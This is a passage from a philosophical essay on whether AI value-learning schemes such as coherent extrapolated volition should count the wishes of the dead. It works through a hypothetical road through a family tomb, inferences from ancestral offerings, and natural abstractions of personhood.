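Baum's discussion of future generations also applies to the dead, because neither group can answer a questionnaire and somebody else has to describe what they would say. Baum calls this measurement by proxy and asks who should act as the proxy. For the dead, the obvious candidates are relatives and diviners, who may have their own reasons for what they report. Unlike future generations, though, the dead have left some evidence of what they would say in their letters, wills and habits.

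Deciding whose values an AI counts also gives people a motive to cheat. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary of a later paper by Seth Baum, warns that people could bias an AI by excluding groups who disagree with them, or even by genocide. A rule that deletes people's values when they die would reward genocide by removing the victims' values from the total. If the AI kept counting the victims, killing them would not remove their values. This is a good reason to count at least some of the dead, although designers could get much of the same protection by fixing the list of people in advance.

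### The case for counting the dead

Maria can want her brother in another country to be safe, even if she will never find out whether he is. She wants more than to believe he is safe, since she would mind if he were being tortured in secret, even if his letters stayed cheerful. If she can have wishes about places where she is not present, it is hard to see why she can't also have wishes about times when she is not alive.

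A rule that counts a wish only while its owner exists also depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which is often vague. Suppose Maria had lived for ten years with severe dementia, remembering nothing of her earlier life. Some people would say she no longer existed during those years, and others that she existed until she died. It seems odd that whether her wish about her funeral counted during that time should depend on which view is right.

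A different argument begins with promises. A woman who promised at twenty to look after her disabled brother may feel at thirty that she would not make the promise again. She may still keep it, partly because she hopes that at forty she will keep the promises she is making now. Generations could cooperate similarly, each honouring some wishes of the previous one and hoping for the same treatment from the next.

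The weakness of this argument is that the next generation may not follow the example. People who want their descendants to protect a forest could do more by leaving good arguments or a well-run trust than by tending their great-grandparents' graves. Still, it would be awkward for them to ask for a respect they had never shown anyone.

The dead also compare well with future people, whose interests many philosophers take seriously. We know that the dead existed, and we know far more about what they wanted. Many were much poorer than people are now, which matters to anyone who gives priority to the worst off. However, an AI cannot make a medieval farmer less hungry, and can act only on his wishes about what came after him.

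Perhaps few people now would want to fulfil those wishes. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800, and thinks that even most abolitionists would have recoiled at interracial marriage. He asks, "should the past have a veto over the future?" He was discussing whether programmers should check a machine's plans before letting it act, but the question applies at least as well to the dead. The dead were about as intelligent as we are, so an AI could study their opinions as evidence of what is right. It could do this without giving an opinion any weight merely because a dead person held it.

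This objection applies much more strongly to counting the wishes of the dead as they stood than to extrapolating them. CEV would work out what the abolitionist would want if he knew more and had argued with people unlike himself, and it would do the same for us. Extrapolation could therefore make the revisions that death prevented. But the dead, unlike the living, cannot protest if the machine misjudges them. Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, and nobody can find out where Edith would have stopped agreeing.

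The dead also outnumber the living by about thirteen to one. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* that about 100 billion people have lived, of whom some 7 billion were alive when he wrote. Baum discusses the same problem of numbers with future generations and with AIs that can copy themselves. He suggests that it would arguably be unjust to exclude AIs merely because they would outvote humans, as white South Africans excluded the black majority. The dead differ from that majority in that they don't have to live under the result.

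How far the dead would outvote the living depends on what the machine counts. If it counts only wishes that people actually had, the dead will have no say on most modern questions, such as broadband policy, because they never had wishes about them. CEV would give them much more influence because it counts what people would want if they knew more. In Yudkowsky's essay, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, but he would still not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips. By the same reasoning, a farmer who died in 1300 has a volition about almost everything. Designers could limit the influence of the dead by giving them a fixed share of the vote regardless of their number, just as each American state has two senators regardless of its population.

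The dead whose wishes we know best were often rich. The philosopher Barry Lam estimates in *Is It Moral to Respect the Wishes of the Dead* (Blog of the APA, 2017) that the wealth tied to the dead probably runs into the trillions, and warns that the economy could come to reflect the preferences of a past aristocracy. A value learner that relied on documents would have a similar bias, because a landowner's will is more likely to survive than anything a slave said about his own burial. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns that AI models may, by default, serve the preferences that are most legible or have the most money behind them. That warning is about the poor and marginalised, but it also applies to most of the dead, who left even fewer records for a model to learn from.

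### A road through a tomb

CEV would not plan roads, since Yudkowsky hoped it would choose a few background rules and leave the details of life to people. A more modest value learner might well advise a planning agency. Suppose a proposed road would run through an old family tomb. Shorter journeys would give the living 100 units of benefit. The 30 descendants would each lose 2 units because they would mind the disturbance on their ancestors' behalf. The tomb contains 50 people who wished to lie undisturbed, and each would lose 1 unit because the road would thwart that wish. People still remember 20 of the 50. The value learner recommends the road if the total benefit minus the total loss is above zero.

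| What the agent counts | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Only the living's own convenience | 100 | 100 |
| Also the descendants' concern | 100 − 60 | 40 |
| Also the wishes of all 50 dead | 100 − 60 − 50 | −10 |
| The descendants' concern and only the 20 remembered dead | 100 − 60 − 20 | 20 |

The agent rejects the road only if it counts all the dead, and even then the result is close. If the designers gave each dead person's wish less than 0.8 times the weight of a living person's, the dead would lose less than 40 units in total and the road would go ahead. The descendants' concern makes up more than half the loss, so an agent that leaves out the dead but listens properly to their descendants already takes most of the loss into account.

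Counting only the remembered dead is close to Mbiti's rule for the living-dead. It limits how many of the dead count, but the 30 forgotten people wanted the same thing as the 20 remembered ones. It also gives the agency a reason to wait. If people remembered 45 of the dead, the total would be −5. Once they had forgotten six of those 45, the total would rise to 1, and the agency could build the same road through the same tomb.

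### Counting the same wish twice

The total of −10 includes both the ancestors' loss and the descendants' concern about it, which may count one loss twice. Suppose the 2 units for Lala, one of the descendants, are only her estimate of how bad the road would be for her great-grandmother. Then they are evidence of a loss already in the sum. If all 60 units are estimates of this kind, the agent should leave them out, and the total is 100 − 50 = 50.

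But Lala may have a stake of her own. A mother is worse off when her son breaks his leg, and counting her distress doesn't count his injury twice. Lala may also want her great-grandmother left in peace, and be worse off herself if that doesn't happen. If all of the descendants' loss is their own in this way, the agent should count all 60 units. If it also counted all the dead, it would reject the road only if more than 50 of the 60 units were the descendants' own.

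The agent could ask Lala how much she would mind the road if she learned that her great-grandmother had never cared where she was buried. Any objection Lala still had wouldn't depend on her great-grandmother's wish. The test may miss some of Lala's own distress, since a mother's distress about her son depends on his being hurt but is still her own. Lala also may not know how much she would mind.

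Even if nothing is counted twice, adding living people's concern for the dead favours the popular dead. An ancestor with thirty devoted descendants gets far more protection than a childless woman who had the same wish. Parfit's restriction, which counts only a person's desires about their own life, would reduce the difference. It would exclude what Lala wants purely for her great-grandmother and keep what she wants for herself, such as a place in the same tomb.

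Dorsey, in *Friendship and the Wishes of the Dead*, thinks that the wishes of the dead matter for some reason other than their well-being or interests. If he is right, it is a mistake to count each of the 50 dead as losing 1 unit. Their wishes might still give the agent a reason to move the road, much as a promise can be a reason to act even when breaking it would make nobody worse off. But the agent would need another way to weigh that reason against shorter journeys.

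### What an offering is evidence of

In the road example, the agent knew what everyone wanted. A real agent would have to infer it, partly from what families do. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes the usual method as encoding people's demonstrated preferences in a reward function, a rule that scores a model's outputs, and criticizes researchers for rarely defining what values are. An agent that watched Pairuan put rice beside his father's coffin might learn that people value rice beside coffins, and arrange for more rice to be put there.

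Suppose a woman puts out a bowl of rice for her dead father every evening. She may think he wants it, she may be expressing gratitude, or she may worry about what the neighbours would say. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| What happens | She thinks he wants it | She is expressing gratitude | She fears the neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| She spends a week where nobody can see her | Carries on | Carries on | Stops |
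| Her brother has already fed him | May not bother | Carries on | Does what the neighbours expect |
| A medium says he would prefer noodles | Changes to noodles | May change | Changes if the neighbours heard |
| She decides he no longer exists | Stops | May carry on | Carries on |

The brother's offering best tests whether the rice is for her father's benefit. If all that matters is that he eats, it makes no difference who feeds him. Confucius evidently thought the giver's part mattered too, since he believed he had to be present at a sacrifice himself. The noodles are a weaker test, because a grateful daughter would also want to give her father something he liked.

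The agent could combine such observations using probabilities. Suppose it starts by giving each explanation a probability of one third. Lin then spends a week alone and keeps putting out the rice. If the probability of her doing that is 0.9 under each of the first two explanations and 0.2 under the third, the explanations' probabilities become 45%, 45% and 10%. Next, still alone, she hears that her brother has fed their father, and puts out her own bowl anyway. If the probabilities of her doing that are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3 under the three explanations, their probabilities become about 24%, 71% and 5%. These figures are invented, and all three explanations could be partly true of Lin, but the agent has learned more from her time alone than it would from a year of ordinary evenings.

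A value learner could ask a person about her values as well as watch what she does, but the results may conflict. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast but thinks that people should drive slowly, so an AI would learn one value by watching her and the opposite by asking her. The Malagasy teacher André Rabeatoandro was in a similar position while he was still paying for reburials that he thought were wrong. An agent that saw only the payments would have wrongly inferred that he approved of them.

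This shows what Lin believes and cares about, not what his father wants. To learn the father's wishes, the agent would do better to look at the father's own life. If he fed his own father for forty years and asked Lin to do the same for him, he probably wanted it, though he too may have been concerned with what the neighbours would think.

His wishes may also have changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines which preferences an AI should follow when people's moral preferences change over time, and finds that methods based on people's choices are poor at identifying how and why those preferences change. With a living person, the agent can wait and ask again. If Lin's father asked for a simple funeral in March and a grand one in June, and died in July, his last request may have been his considered view or the result of a bad week, and the agent can't ask him which.

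### If knowing more removes the ancestors

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a machine would act on what people would want if they knew more. If the dead exist and want things, better information would presumably strengthen people's wish to look after them. Yudkowsky makes the same point about religion in general, saying that if some scripture really is the source of all goodness, "you're covered". This leaves the case in which the dead do not exist and the machine knows it.

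Some reasons for serving ancestors would then disappear. A man who rewraps his mother only because he thinks she is cold would no longer have a reason to buy the cloth, and nobody would need to fear that a neglected ancestor might kill a child. Other reasons don't depend on the dead still existing. Mesak is grateful to his mother for looking after the family while she was alive. The families of Imady would still want an occasion to meet and introduce the children to one another.

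In Yudkowsky's essay, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He learns there are no such beings, but his wish to be free of hatred grows stronger. A descendant's wish to be worthy of her ancestors could outlast her belief in them in the same way. Many people in mainland China visit family graves although few say they believe in ghosts, which suggests that the practice, at least, can continue without the belief. But they may continue out of habit, and CEV might not preserve a habit they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

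Better information would change the sum for the road as well. Suppose that 1.2 of the 2 units each descendant loses depend on believing that the ancestors will suffer. Without that belief, the 30 descendants lose 24 units instead of 60. The dead may have wanted to lie undisturbed for the same reason, so the machine should correct their wishes too. If the same 40% of their loss remains, it falls from 50 to 20. The total is then 100 − 24 − 20 = 56, and the road goes ahead even with all the dead counted. Correcting these beliefs raises the total more than leaving the dead out of the base would.

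Lala might reasonably object if she lost the tomb on the basis of what she would think if she knew something she does not accept. Yudkowsky's own rule for everyday life supports her. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky allows a superintelligence to extrapolate further than a human helper should, but in the same essay he suggests it should be quicker to heed a "no" than a "yes". He then says this might be a rule people adopt later rather than one the system starts with. An agent that followed the rule would need more agreement to open the tomb for a road than to leave it alone.

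### Whether different learners would find the same persons

Some alignment researchers hope that a capable AI will form many of the same concepts as people, because the world makes those concepts useful. They call such concepts natural abstractions. If "person" is one of them, designers might be able to tell an AI to look after persons and trust it to know whom they meant.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study a precise version of the idea. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they will observe but may use different internal concepts, and prove conditions under which one agent's concepts must translate into the other's. Roughly, a concept qualifies if it explains everything that separate pieces of evidence have in common, and if any one piece is enough to reveal it. For example, a tree's species accounts for the similarity between leaves on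 different branches, and a botanist can identify it from one leaf. The proofs still work when the conditions hold only approximately. They give humans and AIs, and humans from different cultures, as examples of agents whose concepts may differ.

Living adults fit this description fairly well. Someone who hears Kioko talk, watches him walk or shakes his hand can tell each time that he is a living human being. After a death, some of the evidence can be present without the rest. Pong Masak's family had his body but not his voice, and Kioko had memories of Mwende but no body to look at. It is therefore unsurprising that people agree about ordinary living adults and disagree about corpses, ancestors and the nameless dead.

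Some of the disagreement doesn't count against a natural abstraction because it is about facts. A Merina woman who expects illness after a neglected reburial and a doctor who doesn't are making different predictions, so the proofs don't apply to them. Other differences are easy to translate. A visitor to Toraja can learn when to call someone *to makula'* without sharing any belief about souls.

"Person" often combines several ideas, such as being alive, belonging to a household and being owed something, and some of these can stop applying at death while others still apply. An AI might learn each idea separately without learning which one its designers meant. Menkiti, for example, doesn't apply the word to newborns, but Gyekye does. This variation is evidence against a single natural concept that covers all these uses, but not against the simpler concepts they combine.

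Moral standing raises a further problem because it doesn't predict anything an agent could observe. Luper and a hedonist could agree about everything that will happen to a tomb, including who will weep when the road opens, and still disagree about whether the people inside are owed anything. The conditions Wentworth and Lorell describe apply to concepts that explain observations. Even if every learner came to use the same concept for whomever people treat as persons, the designers would still have to decide whether to treat the dead as persons.
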